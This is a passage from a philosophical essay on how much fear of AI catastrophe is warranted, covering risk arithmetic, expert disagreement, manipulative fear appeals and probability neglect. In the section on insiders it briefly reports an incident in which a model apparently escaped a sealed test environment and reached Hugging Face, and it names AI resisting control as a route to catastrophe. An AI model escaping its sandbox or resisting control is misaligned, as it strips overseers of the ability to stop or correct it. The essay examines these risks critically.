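Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways each premise could fail, and they find a difficulty with each. The first premise fails if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, but AI is attracting a great deal of talent and money, and its capabilities keep improving. It also fails if humanity bans the research, but a ban would need the whole world to agree, and every country wants the benefits. The second premise fails if powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us, but powerful systems may compete with people for resources and resist attempts to control them. It also fails if people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy us, but the tools and people that monitor AI are fallible.

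Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of their chances of failure, each calculated assuming the earlier safeguards have failed. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. An optimist who gives each a 90% chance of working gets 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each 10% gets about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues reject the optimist's figures and conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%.

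Supporting this conclusion takes more than showing that each safeguard faces a difficulty. In a commentary on the paper, Svarc proposes asking whether the arguments show that the optimist's confidence in each safeguard is unreasonable. Even that may not be enough, because one very reliable safeguard would make up for three poor ones. Anyone who is 99% sure that scientific barriers will stop AI should put the total chance of catastrophe at no more than 1%, however unlikely the other safeguards are to work. That much confidence looks hard to defend in 2026, given the pace of AI research, but a critic of the 5% figure could try to defend it.

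The paper's 5% also can't be compared with a forecast for the next decade, because Cappelen and colleagues are mainly considering a few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. They think the difficulties they describe apply to shorter periods too, but one depends heavily on time: they argue that even a small risk of failed oversight accumulates. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% over a thousand years but only about 1% over ten.

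The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the method tends to overestimate the danger, because people may forget some ways of surviving. For example, many superhuman systems with different goals might each stop the others from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues count this as an unusual case of oversight, but Dung answers that someone who didn't think of it when estimating the chance of oversight will still have made that chance too low. Arguments that begin with ways of being destroyed tend to underestimate the danger, because people will forget some of those. He recommends using both methods and treating the results as an upper and a lower bound. This is good advice, but the bounds depend on the estimates behind them, so a person who is far too confident about alignment will get an "upper bound" that is too low.

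### Whether insiders are good judges

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepts that the AI company employees who issued warnings in September were sincere. He objects that hardly anyone asked for their reasons, but he doesn't offer a lower estimate of his own. Hubinger's figure, he writes, "seems plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, to explain how AI could cause extinction, Coxon pointed to a widely reported incident in which an OpenAI model found a way out of a sealed test environment and gained access to Hugging Face, an AI platform. Ball says he could have made up that story himself, without any inside knowledge.

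He also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that the usual safeguards against hacking were off and that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball thinks the engineers could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. This is a fair correction to talk of a model "going rogue", but it isn't very reassuring, because inattentive engineers are one way oversight could fail.

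In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball goes further and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. He notes that Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness dismay cognitive scientists, and that drug developers are just as unhappy with the forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. Ball's explanation is that the companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men who build what the rest of us can't understand, and now seem to believe it themselves.

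This kind of bias is a reason to look again at what insiders think, much as M's jealousy gave her a reason to look again at her daughter-in-law. But it can distort their views in either direction. People who have given their careers to AI are likely to overrate how powerful it will become, which raises their confidence in the first premise. They also have reason to believe that their own work is safe, which lowers their confidence in the second. People close to the field also sometimes predict too little. Lifland and colleagues, who follow the companies closely from outside, underestimated in their last forecast how much AI was already speeding up research. And a figure that nobody has justified could be too low as easily as too high.

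The main reply to Ball is that insiders have evidence other people lack. They use models before release, see how much of the research AI is doing, and know what safety plans their companies have. When Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control, he is well placed to know. But that evidence bears mainly on whether progress will stall and whether alignment is going well. An estimate of the chance of extinction also depends on whether governments will agree to a ban, and an engineer has no special knowledge of that. So outsiders should give insiders' testimony a good deal of weight on technical questions, but less weight on the overall chance of extinction. They should also ask what the insiders' evidence is, for the reason Coxon's answer on CNN shows.

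In *We're all going to die*, Ball says that the real counterargument is about framing, not probabilities. One framing he rightly attacks is the idea that technical advance is practically a law of nature. But if people can decide not to build something, a ban is more likely than the industry assumes and the first premise is less likely to be true, so his objection to this framing is also an argument about probabilities.

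Ball also reports the worry that talk of extinction may obscure fraud, deepfakes and other present harms. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar complaints about the attention given to speculative scenarios. These complaints, if true, are reasons to talk about extinction less, but they don't make extinction less likely.

### How disagreement affects warrant

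When experts disagree, a person could settle on a middling amount of fear, but the disagreement itself doesn't determine how to combine their estimates. Suppose three equally trustworthy advisers put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 5% and 95%. The mean is 33%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three figures multiplied together) is 3.6%. Leaving out the most pessimistic adviser lowers the mean to about 2.6%. Someone who accepts 33% has reason to be much more frightened than someone who accepts 2.6%. The advisers may also have read the same books and talked mostly to each other, in which case their three opinions provide little more evidence than one.

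An intermediate level of fear can be reasonable even if no expert recommends it. If one doctor is sure that a lump is harmless and another is sure that it is cancer, the patient should be quite afraid, even though one doctor will think she is too afraid and the other will think she is not afraid enough. The only problem is that "the middle" could mean many different levels of fear.

Another response is to suspend judgement about the probability. Axios notes that inside an AI company a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, so some people who give numbers may be closer to suspending judgement than they sound. Such an estimate is unlike an aircraft accident rate, which is calculated from many flights. But suspending judgement doesn't justify calm. Blatter's investor is afraid because she doesn't know whether she has lost her money. Someone who can see how AI catastrophe might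 happen but can't put a number on it also has reason for some fear, though she can't say how much.

It seems more plausible that the evidence permits several levels of fear. If each of the four safeguards has a 60% chance of working, the probability of destruction is about 2.6%, but if each has a 40% chance, it is about 13%. Two careful people who have read the same papers could easily differ by that much about whether alignment or a ban would work, and it is hard to see what published evidence would show that either was unreasonable. So one may be seriously worried and the other alarmed, and both reactions may be warranted.

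Even when experts disagree, an extreme estimate needs a strong argument. To reach a 95% chance of destruction overall, a person who treats the safeguards alike must give each no more than about a 1.3% chance of working. To reach 95% on the assumption that someone builds extremely powerful AI, she need only doubt alignment and oversight, but she must give each no more than about a 2.5% chance. According to the critical review, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would lose about as obviously as a human would lose at chess to Stockfish, a very strong chess program. If they are right, the same superiority would defeat every safeguard, and the low figures are reasonable. Someone who is sure that nothing will happen needs an equally good argument. Neither side can get its argument from the surveys, where most of the medians for the worst outcomes lie between 1% and 10%.

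So to show that the legislator is too afraid, the critic has to show that her fear is stronger than any reasonable weighing of the evidence would support. Citing a calmer expert isn't enough. Likewise, an advocate who calls her complacent has to show that her fear is weaker than any reasonable weighing would support.

### Giving the worse forecast more weight

Hans Jonas held that when forecasts conflict and the harm would be irreversible, the worse forecast deserves more weight. As Ferguson explains, Jonas thought earlier ethics had not prepared people for the power they had acquired, since neither Aristotle nor Kant could have predicted that humans would be able to destroy all human life. He therefore wanted people to open themselves to fear even of "merely conjectural and distant forecasts".

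We shouldn't believe the most pessimistic forecast just because the outcome it predicts would be terrible, since that doesn't make the outcome more probable. Following this rule would also let the most pessimistic forecaster determine how much everyone fears, and someone more pessimistic can always come along. Irreversibility doesn't justify more fear than extinction already merits, because it is much of what makes extinction so bad. Counting it again would make the fear too strong.

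Jonas's rule does much better as advice about what to do. Suppose two equally credible forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and 20%. The average is 10.5%, and 10 of those percentage points come from the pessimist's forecast. A government that only added up expected deaths would therefore already be guided mostly by the worse forecast, even though it believed both equally. Irreversibility gives it a further reason for caution, because it can usually release a delayed system later if the optimist turns out to be right, but it can't undo an extinction.

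It can take that precaution without anyone feeling the fear that would suit a 20% chance. Jonas wanted people to imagine the harm until they feared it, which could help someone who says "10%" and feels nothing. But the exercise would test her feelings fairly only if she also imagined ways humanity might survive.

Jonas's rule also works less well when delay can cause irreversible harm. If a pause in developing advanced AI delays a cancer cure by five years, the people it would have saved in that time can't be brought back. A country that pauses alone may also permanently lose its lead to a less careful rival. Extinction is incomparably worse than either, but when there are irreversible harms on both sides, a government has to ask how likely each one is, and the rule was supposed to make that question less pressing.

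## When frightening people becomes manipulation

The man at the garden gate shouts that a dog is a killer, although he privately expects it to nip someone about once a year. He has misled the woman he is shouting at, and most people would say that he has also manipulated her. People often work on one another's emotions without manipulating anyone, so we can't fully explain the manipulation by saying that he worked on her emotions instead of giving her reasons.

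The usual example is the graphic warning on a cigarette packet. A smoker who already knows that smoking causes lung cancer learns nothing new from a photograph of a diseased lung, and the officials who chose it wanted to frighten him. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that such pictures aren't obviously manipulative. Asking a child how she would feel if somebody took her toys isn't obviously manipulative either, and neither is wearing a suit to an interview.

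Fear is sometimes a rational response, so some frightening photographs are a kind of rational persuasion. We need a definition that distinguishes them from the others, and this one doesn't.

Whether someone hides what they are doing is not a very useful test of manipulation. Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign ran a television advertisement, known as Daisy, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion and a voiceover insinuates that Barry Goldwater would probably start a nuclear war. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) notes that people often treat Daisy as a textbook case of manipulation, though Johnson's campaign made no secret of wanting to turn voters against Goldwater.

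The photograph of the lung would arouse the same fear in the same way on a packet of chewing gum, but it would be manipulative there, because chewing gum doesn't cause lung cancer. The difference seems to be whether the fear fits the thing people are supposed to fear.

### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) develops this idea into a general account. He compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that other people can move. Each lever has an ideal setting, and acting manipulatively means trying to move a lever further from its ideal setting. This is the best-known version of the trickery account, which holds that manipulation means getting someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention.

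Beliefs should be true, so lying is one form of manipulation. A person should also attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to her situation. It is therefore manipulative to mislead someone even without saying anything false, as a charity does when it describes its good cause but doesn't mention how much of the money goes on salaries. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do, so waving a cake at someone who has decided to fast is manipulative too.

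An emotion should rest on true beliefs, and it should be the right emotion. In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic. Paul, who wants Peter to dislike her, tries to make Peter angry about it when Peter has reason only to be sad. Finally, an emotion should draw attention to things in proportion to their relevance. Jill is anxious about possible layoffs at work. While she and Jack are arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the layoffs so that she will be too anxious to resist him. Jill's anxiety may be fitting, and Jack has said nothing false, but he is using her anxiety to influence a decision that has nothing to do with her job. A senator who talked about human extinction to hurry through an unrelated farm bill would be doing the same thing.

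These norms explain why a speaker can arouse fear of a real danger without manipulating anyone. Noggle imagines someone describing starving children in Rwanda so vividly that a listener becomes sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. The speaker uses something other than argument, but moves the listener towards the ideal setting. Similarly, if a man says there is a 10% chance of everyone dying and feels nothing, an advocate can describe the danger until he is seriously afraid, which brings his fear closer to what his own estimate merits.

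The same speech can therefore be manipulative for one audience and harmless for another. Noggle says that to know whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him angry, we would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. The same is true of fear. If the advocate gives her speech to someone she knows already lies awake every night, she is probably pushing his fear further from the ideal.

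### Whose standard counts

People disagree about how much fear AI merits, so it matters whose standard is used. Noggle doubts that there is an objective standard for every emotion, since reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for hope or worry. He considers using the standard of the person being influenced, but chooses the influencer's. By that standard, an advocate manipulates people if she tries to make them more afraid than she thinks they should be.

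His first reason is that whether someone is lying depends on what they believe. If you tell me something you believe to be false, you have lied to me even if it turns out to be true, and a man who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not a liar. His other reason is that people should be able to tell whether they are breaking a rule against manipulation. An advocate can know whether she is exaggerating even if she does not know how dangerous AI is.

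Claudia Mills, another philosopher, also uses the influencer's standard. She holds that manipulators offer reasons they know to be bad and disguise them as good ones. Noggle objects that some manipulators don't offer reasons at all. Someone who plays ominous music over pictures of a data centre, for example, gives no argument.

As Noggle explains, the political theorist Keith Dowding sets out conditions that are enough to keep persuasion free of manipulation and coercion, and they require more than sincerity. Speakers should appeal only to reasons that convinced them, and should care more about reaching the truth or a genuine agreement than about winning. They should also feel any emotion they arouse, and for the same reasons they give the audience. A politician who fears immigrants because they may vote for the other party breaks this last condition if he frightens voters with talk of crime.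 The head of an AI company who worried only about competitors but told legislators to worry about extinction would break it too.

Dowding's conditions are too strict to define manipulation, though he doesn't quite offer them as a definition. A surgeon who has seen a thousand infected wounds may feel no fear while she frightens a patient into taking his antibiotics, but she rightly thinks he should be afraid. Similarly, a researcher who has believed for ten years that the chance of catastrophe is 10% may have become calm about it, perhaps sensibly, and can still tell a newcomer that it is frightening.

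Other philosophers prefer an objective standard. Jason Hanna holds that manipulators introduce mental states or reasons that are in fact faulty, whatever the manipulators believe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein alongside him. Anne Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. She also adds the condition that the manipulated person's beliefs, desires or emotions must fall short in ways that are typically, or probably, against that person's interests.

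Nobody can yet check whether fear of AI catastrophe is fitting, so an objective standard can only be based on whether the evidence warrants that fear.

### Four advocates

Suppose 10% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, and no reasonable weighing of the evidence supports 50% or 95%. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this, but the example needs some figure. Four advocates each give a talk and show a frightening film. They differ in what they believe and in how afraid they want their audiences to be.

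| Advocate | Honest estimate | Fear invited would suit | Influencer's standard (Noggle) | Dowding's conditions on emotion | Objective standard (Hanna) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10% | 10% | Not manipulative | Met, if she feels that fear for the reasons she gives | Not manipulative |
| Ben | 10% | 95% | Manipulative | Broken | Manipulative |
| Carla | 95% | 95% | Not manipulative | Met, if she feels that fear for the reasons she gives | Manipulative |
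| Dev | 50% | 95% | Manipulative | Broken | Manipulative |

Ben can frighten people too much without stating a false number. He can say "10%" and then show a film of a family counting down its last ten minutes, because he wants his audience to feel as they would if a doctor had told them they were dying. By his own standards, that is much more fear than the danger warrants. Mills would call this manipulation if he also offered bad reasons, such as the claim that no serious person doubts the danger. If he relies on the film alone, it is less clear that her definition applies.

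Ben might say that audiences always discount what campaigners tell them, so he aims for 95% to get 10%. If he really expects this, he isn't trying to make anyone too afraid, and it is harder to call him manipulative on Noggle's account. But he must know that some viewers will take the film at face value, so he is at best being reckless with them.

Dev has made two separate mistakes, so a critic who shows that 50% is too high hasn't shown that Dev is manipulating anyone. If he corrected his estimate to 10% and gave the same talk, he would be exactly like Ben. He would be sincere if he kept his estimate and toned down the film to match it, but his audience would still end up too afraid.

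The accounts differ on whether Carla is manipulating people. Hanna's side can point out that Carla's listeners go home with far more fear than the evidence warrants, and that her sincerity doesn't correct this. But if that makes her a manipulator, people who disagree about the evidence will have to regard each other as manipulators, even when everyone is honest. Carla would also have to settle the whole dispute about AI to find out whether she is manipulating people, because examining her own motives wouldn't be enough.

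The case of another advocate, Eve, is an even clearer reason to prefer the influencer's standard. Eve thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1%, but she tries to make people as afraid as they would be of a 10% chance. The evidence in fact supports 10%, so they end up about as afraid as they should be. By an objective standard she has done nothing manipulative, even though she tried to deceive them about how afraid to be and failed only by luck.

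So it seems best to say that Carla has given people unwarranted fear but has not manipulated them. Noggle says such people can still be at fault. His example is a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear. The racist thinks the fear is appropriate, so he isn't acting manipulatively, but he may be worse than someone who only pretends to be racist, because he really holds racist beliefs.

### Honest error and negligence

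Whether Carla is at fault depends on how she reached 95%. If she spent years on the arguments, read the best replies to them and was still convinced, she has made an honest error. If she picked up the figure from a forum and has never read anyone who disagrees, she is negligent, like a man who repeats a rumour about a dog when he could ask the owner standing next to him.

Carla's case is more awkward if she believes that people ought to be as afraid as it takes to get AI regulated, and that this happens to be the level of fear that would fit a 95% chance of catastrophe. She has confused useful fear with fitting fear. But she sincerely thinks terror is the ideal state for her audience, so it seems she can terrify them without manipulating them.

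Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, objects that Noggle leaves it unclear whether influencers must make some effort to see things from the other person's position before deciding what is ideal for her. Werner argues that if an influencer-centred account doesn't depend on whether the influencer's beliefs about that ideal are valid, it can't supply a requirement of this sort that makes the account plausible and definite enough.

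Noggle could reply that the relevant ideal is about how much fear is appropriate, and that Carla only has a view about how much would be useful. That seems a good answer, but it restricts what can count as an ideal, so the influencer's opinion is no longer the only thing that matters. A modest version of Werner's requirement would be that the advocate must at least have asked how afraid her listeners would want to be if they knew what she knows, which Carla hasn't done.

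An advocate can also be negligent about how her message affects people. Ada may want her audience to be as afraid as a 10% chance of catastrophe merits, but choose a film that gives people nightmares for a month. She was careless if she never thought about the film's effects, but merely unlucky if she showed it to some volunteers first and they were fine. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks people can manipulate others without intending to mislead them, if they are trying to get their way and are reckless about how they do it. On her view, some careless advocates are manipulators.

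Critics usually can't see into an advocate's mind, and Noggle concludes that people should mostly examine their own intentions instead of accusing strangers. Manipulation is even harder to judge when a message has many authors. Noggle asks whose attitude counts when dozens of people work on one campaign advertisement. If Ben and Carla signed the same open letter, written to invite the fear that suits a 95% chance of catastrophe, he could be manipulating readers while she was being sincere. To accuse the whole group, a critic needs evidence about what its members believed, such as private estimates far below what the letter implies.

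### Accurate fear

Ada believes what the evidence supports and invites fear that fits it, but Michael Klenk thinks someone like her might still be manipulating people. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk 2021) defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons to do, think or feel it.

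Suppose Ada tests two films. One explains how the safeguards against a catastrophe could fail, and the other shows a ticking clock. Both leave viewers about as afraid as they should be, but the clock film brings in more donations, so she uses it. On Klenk's account this is manipulation, even though the fear is fitting, because she would have used the film even if it taught viewers nothing.

Klenk borrows a case from Barnhill to show that manipulation needn't be hidden. Janice wants to visit New York, but her father Mike thinks it is too dangerous. He keeps telling her that if she goes, her parents will be "sick with fear". He knows this will make her feel very guilty, and he sincerely thinks she should feel that way. She cancels the trip. Mike hides nothing, yet it is natural to say that he manipulated her. The case also counts against the influencer's standard, because by that standard he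 did nothing manipulative.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues against the trickery account, partly with two cases from politics. One politician makes sexist remarks because he wants his opponents to react with anger that puts off undecided voters. Their anger is reasonable, but he has manipulated them. Another politician gives good arguments for protecting the environment and wins, although she doesn't care about the environment. Klenk thinks she is manipulating people too.

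The trickery account can probably cover the first of these politicians. He hopes his opponents will fall into a faulty pattern of attention, focusing so much on the insult that they forget what their anger will do to the election. The environmental politician is harder to cover, though she may be a hypocrite rather than a manipulator. If an AI executive gave legislators a sound argument for fearing AI only because he wanted rules that would ruin a competitor, they would be right to distrust him and to check what he left out, but the argument would still be sound. Mike's case supports Klenk best, since Mike seems to be using Janice's guilt as a tool whether or not she deserves to feel it.

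Klenk thinks a picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons if it helps someone recognise them, so the photograph of the lung may be acceptable if officials chose it to show what cancer is like. He also doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, since parents often manipulate small children. His charge against Ada is therefore milder than it sounds. The draft of *Interpersonal Manipulation* also requires that the method reveal reasons. Under that condition, an advocate who tried hard to explain the danger but explained it badly would be a manipulator. It would be better to leave the condition out, as the earlier definition does.

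Even so, Ada's viewers have something to complain about. They are as afraid as they should be, but they don't know why that much fear is warranted. If new evidence lowers the estimated risk from 10% to 1% next year, the people who saw the explanation can work out that they should be less afraid, but the people who saw the clock won't know how to adjust their fear.

### Pressure and other faults

Some manipulation doesn't seem to involve faulty fear or hidden motives. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are examples, and some philosophers describe them as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagine a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't persuaded that he needs it, but he gives in because refusing would be awkward.

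Pressure of this kind has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. Suppose Ada tells a colleague that if he won't sign her letter, everyone in the office will conclude he doesn't care whether their children live. He fears their contempt, and his fear may be fitting, since they really will despise him. Testing only whether his fear is fitting would miss what is wrong here. Noggle's norm about relevance explains part of the problem, because the office's contempt isn't a reason to think the letter is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle suggests in a later book that trickery and pressure both work by getting someone to make a mistake, because people who yield to manipulative pressure are acting against their own better judgment.

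Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, doubts that any definition will cover all these cases. He treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none of which is essential. Manipulators typically treat a person as a mechanism to be operated. They may exploit her psychological weaknesses, hide what they are doing, affect her in ways she doesn't want, or do something she wouldn't expect in that situation. An influence is more clearly manipulative the more of these features it has and the more strongly it has them. A senator who describes human extinction in a debate on AI has few of them. A visitor who was supposed to talk to twelve-year-olds about careers in computing but instead shows them a film about their own deaths has several, even if the film is accurate.

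Cohen also thinks that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because so much of it is harmless, such as soothing a nervous guest at a party. If he is right, a critic has to show more than that a warning is somewhat manipulative. For arguments like this, Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that provoked the charge and asking whether it is objectionable. Someone who complains that a warning about AI is manipulative may mean that the speaker doesn't believe it, that he doesn't care whether anyone understands it, or that he is bullying people into agreement. The speaker would need to answer each complaint differently, and only the first is about the size of the fear.

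### Making a frightening speech answerable

An audience can see what a speaker is willing to defend, even though it can't see her honest estimate. In *A Normative Pragmatic Model of Making Fear Appeals*, Innocenti (2011) studies Virginia's convention on ratifying the United States Constitution. Delegates on both sides constantly predicted disaster, and they accused each other of scaremongering. Innocenti asks why a fear appeal, meaning a message that describes a threat to arouse fear and so change belief or behaviour, could put reasonable pressure on people who had every opportunity to reject it.

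Her answer begins with the risks a speaker takes. A delegate who predicted that the Union would dissolve could expect his opponents to accuse him of poor judgment or fear-mongering. If he acknowledged this and made the prediction anyway, his listeners had some reason to think he had looked into the matter. Keeping quiet was risky too, since people could later blame him for failing to warn them.

He took a further risk by giving his grounds, because his opponents could attack them. But they could hardly ignore them. One delegate said of fears whose grounds he hadn't heard, "I will consider them as imaginary". Once the delegate had heard the grounds, he had to answer them or look as though he hadn't been listening.

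Patrick Henry, who opposed ratification of the US Constitution, warned the delegates of despotism and of sheriffs sucking their blood. His opponents replied that he had frightened people instead of arguing. Henry acknowledged that his views might seem extravagant and said he was anxious not to share the blame if tyranny came. Innocenti thinks he talked about his own character so much because his intense language made him especially vulnerable to the charge of manipulation. She adds that a speech like his can improve a debate even if it persuades few people, because the audience will demand better reasons and have to offer some of its own.

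Innocenti contrasts this with two other ways of judging fear appeals. Michael Pfau, who draws on Aristotle, says a responsible speaker points to a danger people have underrated and aims to open a discussion of what to do about it. He is suspicious of speakers who intensify a fear the audience already has. Douglas Walton treats a fear appeal as an argument, with premises the audience can question. She objects that Pfau's test depends on what is in people's minds and that Walton's approach leaves out features such as intense language.

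An advocate could use her approach without having read any of this. "There is a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2050, because the companies don't know how to control the systems they plan to build" gives people a figure, a date and a reason, all of which they can challenge. "We are running out of time" gives them much less. Ben would be uncomfortable saying the first sentence before showing his film, since someone might ask why the film makes a 10% chance look almost certain.

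But stating grounds doesn't prove that a speaker is honest, and AI advocates risk less by stating theirs than the delegates in Virginia did. The delegates spent three weeks in a room with opponents who could reply, while someone who posts a video may never have to answer anyone. If he gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and none occurs, that doesn't show he was wrong, because he considered that outcome 90% likely. His critics therefore have to examine his reasons instead of waiting to see what happens.

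### Manipulation to prevent a catastrophe

Ben might admit that he is manipulating people but say it is worth it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an FBI interrogator, Irving, who has captured a terrorist, Tonya. She has hidden a bomb in a city and won't say where. If Irving can find the bomb in time by manipulating her, hardly anyone would say he should let it explode. So manipulation is probably not always wrong.

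Philosophers describe what is left of the objection in two ways. Some say that manipulation is always wrong to a degree, but that saving the city outweighs the wrong. On this view, Irving should still use an honest method if he has one that works. Others say that manipulation is only presumed to be wrong, and that the presumption fails in Tonya's case, so Irving has no moral reason to look for another method. Baron combines these views, holding that manipulation is not wrong at all in some settings, such as a play that works on the audience's emotions, but that in others it is a real wrong, which something more important may outweigh. A novelist therefore needs no excuse for terrifying her readers with an AI apocalypse, but Ben needs one for frightening his audience, because they came to find out how much danger they are in.

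Noggle thinks that manipulation degrades people because it thwarts their efforts to think and feel as they should, but he allows that some things are worse. He also considers cases in which the only way to get a person to a better state is to push her into a faulty one first. Whether this is permissible depends partly on how important the better state is and how bad the faulty one is. An advocate might plan to terrify the public until a law passes and then calm everyone down, but it is hard to think of a campaign that calmed people afterwards.

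The stakes seem to favour Ben. Suppose a law would reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, preventing 80 million deaths in expectation. An honest campaign has a 30% chance of getting it passed, and Ben's has a 40% chance as long as nobody finds out what he really believes. His exaggeration would then save an extra eight million lives in expectation, which makes concern about a film seem minor.

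But the same stakes also make failure worse, so Ben can't assume that exaggerating will help just because the danger is enormous. If there is a one-in-four chance that somebody publishes his private estimate, and the resulting scandal would defeat the law, his chance of success falls from 40% to 30%. That is no better than an honest campaign, and he has also made the next warning harder to believe.

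Ben also differs from Irving in other ways. Irving knows there is a bomb, and he manipulates the person who planted it. Ben would be manipulating innocent citizens to win their support for a law, and Noggle notes that manipulation seems to undermine the consent that makes democratic government legitimate. Someone who believes that AI will soon cure cancer could also use Ben's argument to justify exaggerating the harms of regulation, and he would be just as sure that lives depended on it.

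Manipulation might be excusable in a private emergency. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that a system will escape control and kill everyone if her manager switches it on tonight. He has heard her arguments and dismissed them. If she gets him to leave it off by telling him it is certain to kill his children, she has manipulated him, but it would be hard to blame her. Ben, however, has months to make his case, and a 10% chance of everyone dying is already frightening without exaggeration.

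## How fear can push probability out of view

If Ben said "10%" before showing his film of a family's last ten minutes, everyone in the room would hear the number. But many of them might go home as frightened as if he had said 1% or 95%.

Cass Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a bad outcome arouses strong emotion, people respond to how bad it is and hardly at all to how likely it is. He calls this probability neglect. He thinks large differences in probability still affect what people do, but much less than they should.

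### From a picture to a feeling

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) explains how fear could lead people to neglect probability. When people face a risk, they estimate how bad and how likely the possible outcomes are, and they also have feelings such as dread. The estimates and feelings usually agree, but when they don't, the feelings often determine what people do. This is why someone who knows that flying is safe may still take the train.

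The feelings depend heavily on mental images. It is more upsetting to hear that a lorry rolled onto Jack's car and crushed his skull than to hear that he died in a road accident, though the outcome is the same. In an experiment by Shiv and Huber, people chose between a product with a dull drawback, such as a higher price, and one with a worrying drawback, such as a computer's lack of power protection. Asking people to think about their feelings made the worrying drawback count for more, unless they were also told not to imagine using the product.

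A mental image doesn't contain a probability. People imagine winning the lottery in much the same way whether the chance is one in ten thousand or one in ten million. A father who imagines his children dying will imagine the same thing whether the chance is 1% or 50%, so he may feel about the same fear.

Several experimenters have tested this with electric shocks. Volunteers waited through a countdown, knowing it might end in a painful shock, while experimenters measured their heart rate and skin conductance. The volunteers' bodies reacted more when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of the shock made no difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that fear may be "sensitive to the possibility rather than the probability" of harm.

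A frightened person may still take probability into account when making a judgement, even if it doesn't affect how afraid they are. Weber and Hsee asked people how much they would pay for various risky investments, and how worried they would be while waiting for the result. The prices depended on the probabilities of gain and loss, but the worry hardly did. These people could apparently worry too much about an unlikely loss and still price the investment sensibly. But an investment isn't very frightening, and people may find this harder when they could lose their family.

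### What people pay to avoid a shock

*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) compared outcomes that arouse strong feelings, which it called affect-rich, with outcomes that don't. Some people imagined an experiment in which they might get a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others imagined one in which they might have to pay a $20 penalty. Each person learned that the chance was 1%, 99% or 100%, and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part.

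Sunstein ran a similar experiment with 83 law students, who said how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was of cancer. Others also read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful and would eat away at their internal organs. The table gives medians for the penalty and the shock, and means for the cancer.

| What people paid to avoid | Lower probability | Higher probability | Increase in probability | Increase in payment |
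|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 (at 1%) | $18 (at 99%) | 99 times | 18 times |
| Electric shock | $7 (at 1%) | $10 (at 99%) | 99 times | 1.4 times |
| Cancer, plain description | $71 (1 in 1,000,000) | $194 (1 in 100,000) | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| Cancer, gruesome description | $133 (1 in 1,000,000) | $241 (1 in 100,000) | 10 times | 1.8 times |

If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents, but the median payment was $7. People also paid too much to avoid a 1% chance of the $20 penalty, but their payments were much closer to its average cost of 20 cents. Sunstein's results suggest the same pattern, but with only about twenty students in each group, the difference between the plain and gruesome descriptions was not statistically significant.

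One objection to the shock experiment is that the cash penalty is easier to think about than the shock. Most people can work out 1% of $20, but nobody knows the price of a shock. Another is that the two outcomes may not have been equally bad. Makani et al. (2024) describe a later experiment by Pachur and colleagues that dealt with this second problem. Swiss students first said how much they would pay to avoid medication side effects such as memory loss and diarrhoea. The experimenters then used each student's prices to construct the affect-rich and affect-poor options. Makani et al. cite this and several other laboratory studies as showing that people make worse decisions about affect-rich outcomes.

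Rottenstreich and Hsee also proposed that an emotionally attractive prize, such as a kiss from a film star, gains appeal over cash when both are unlikely. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tested this in a large replication, *Many Labs 2*, and found a small effect in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online record of replications, gives the odds ratio as 0.87 and classes the replication as failed. *Many Labs 2* didn't test the shock result, but the same theory was supposed to explain both, so the shock result now looks less secure.

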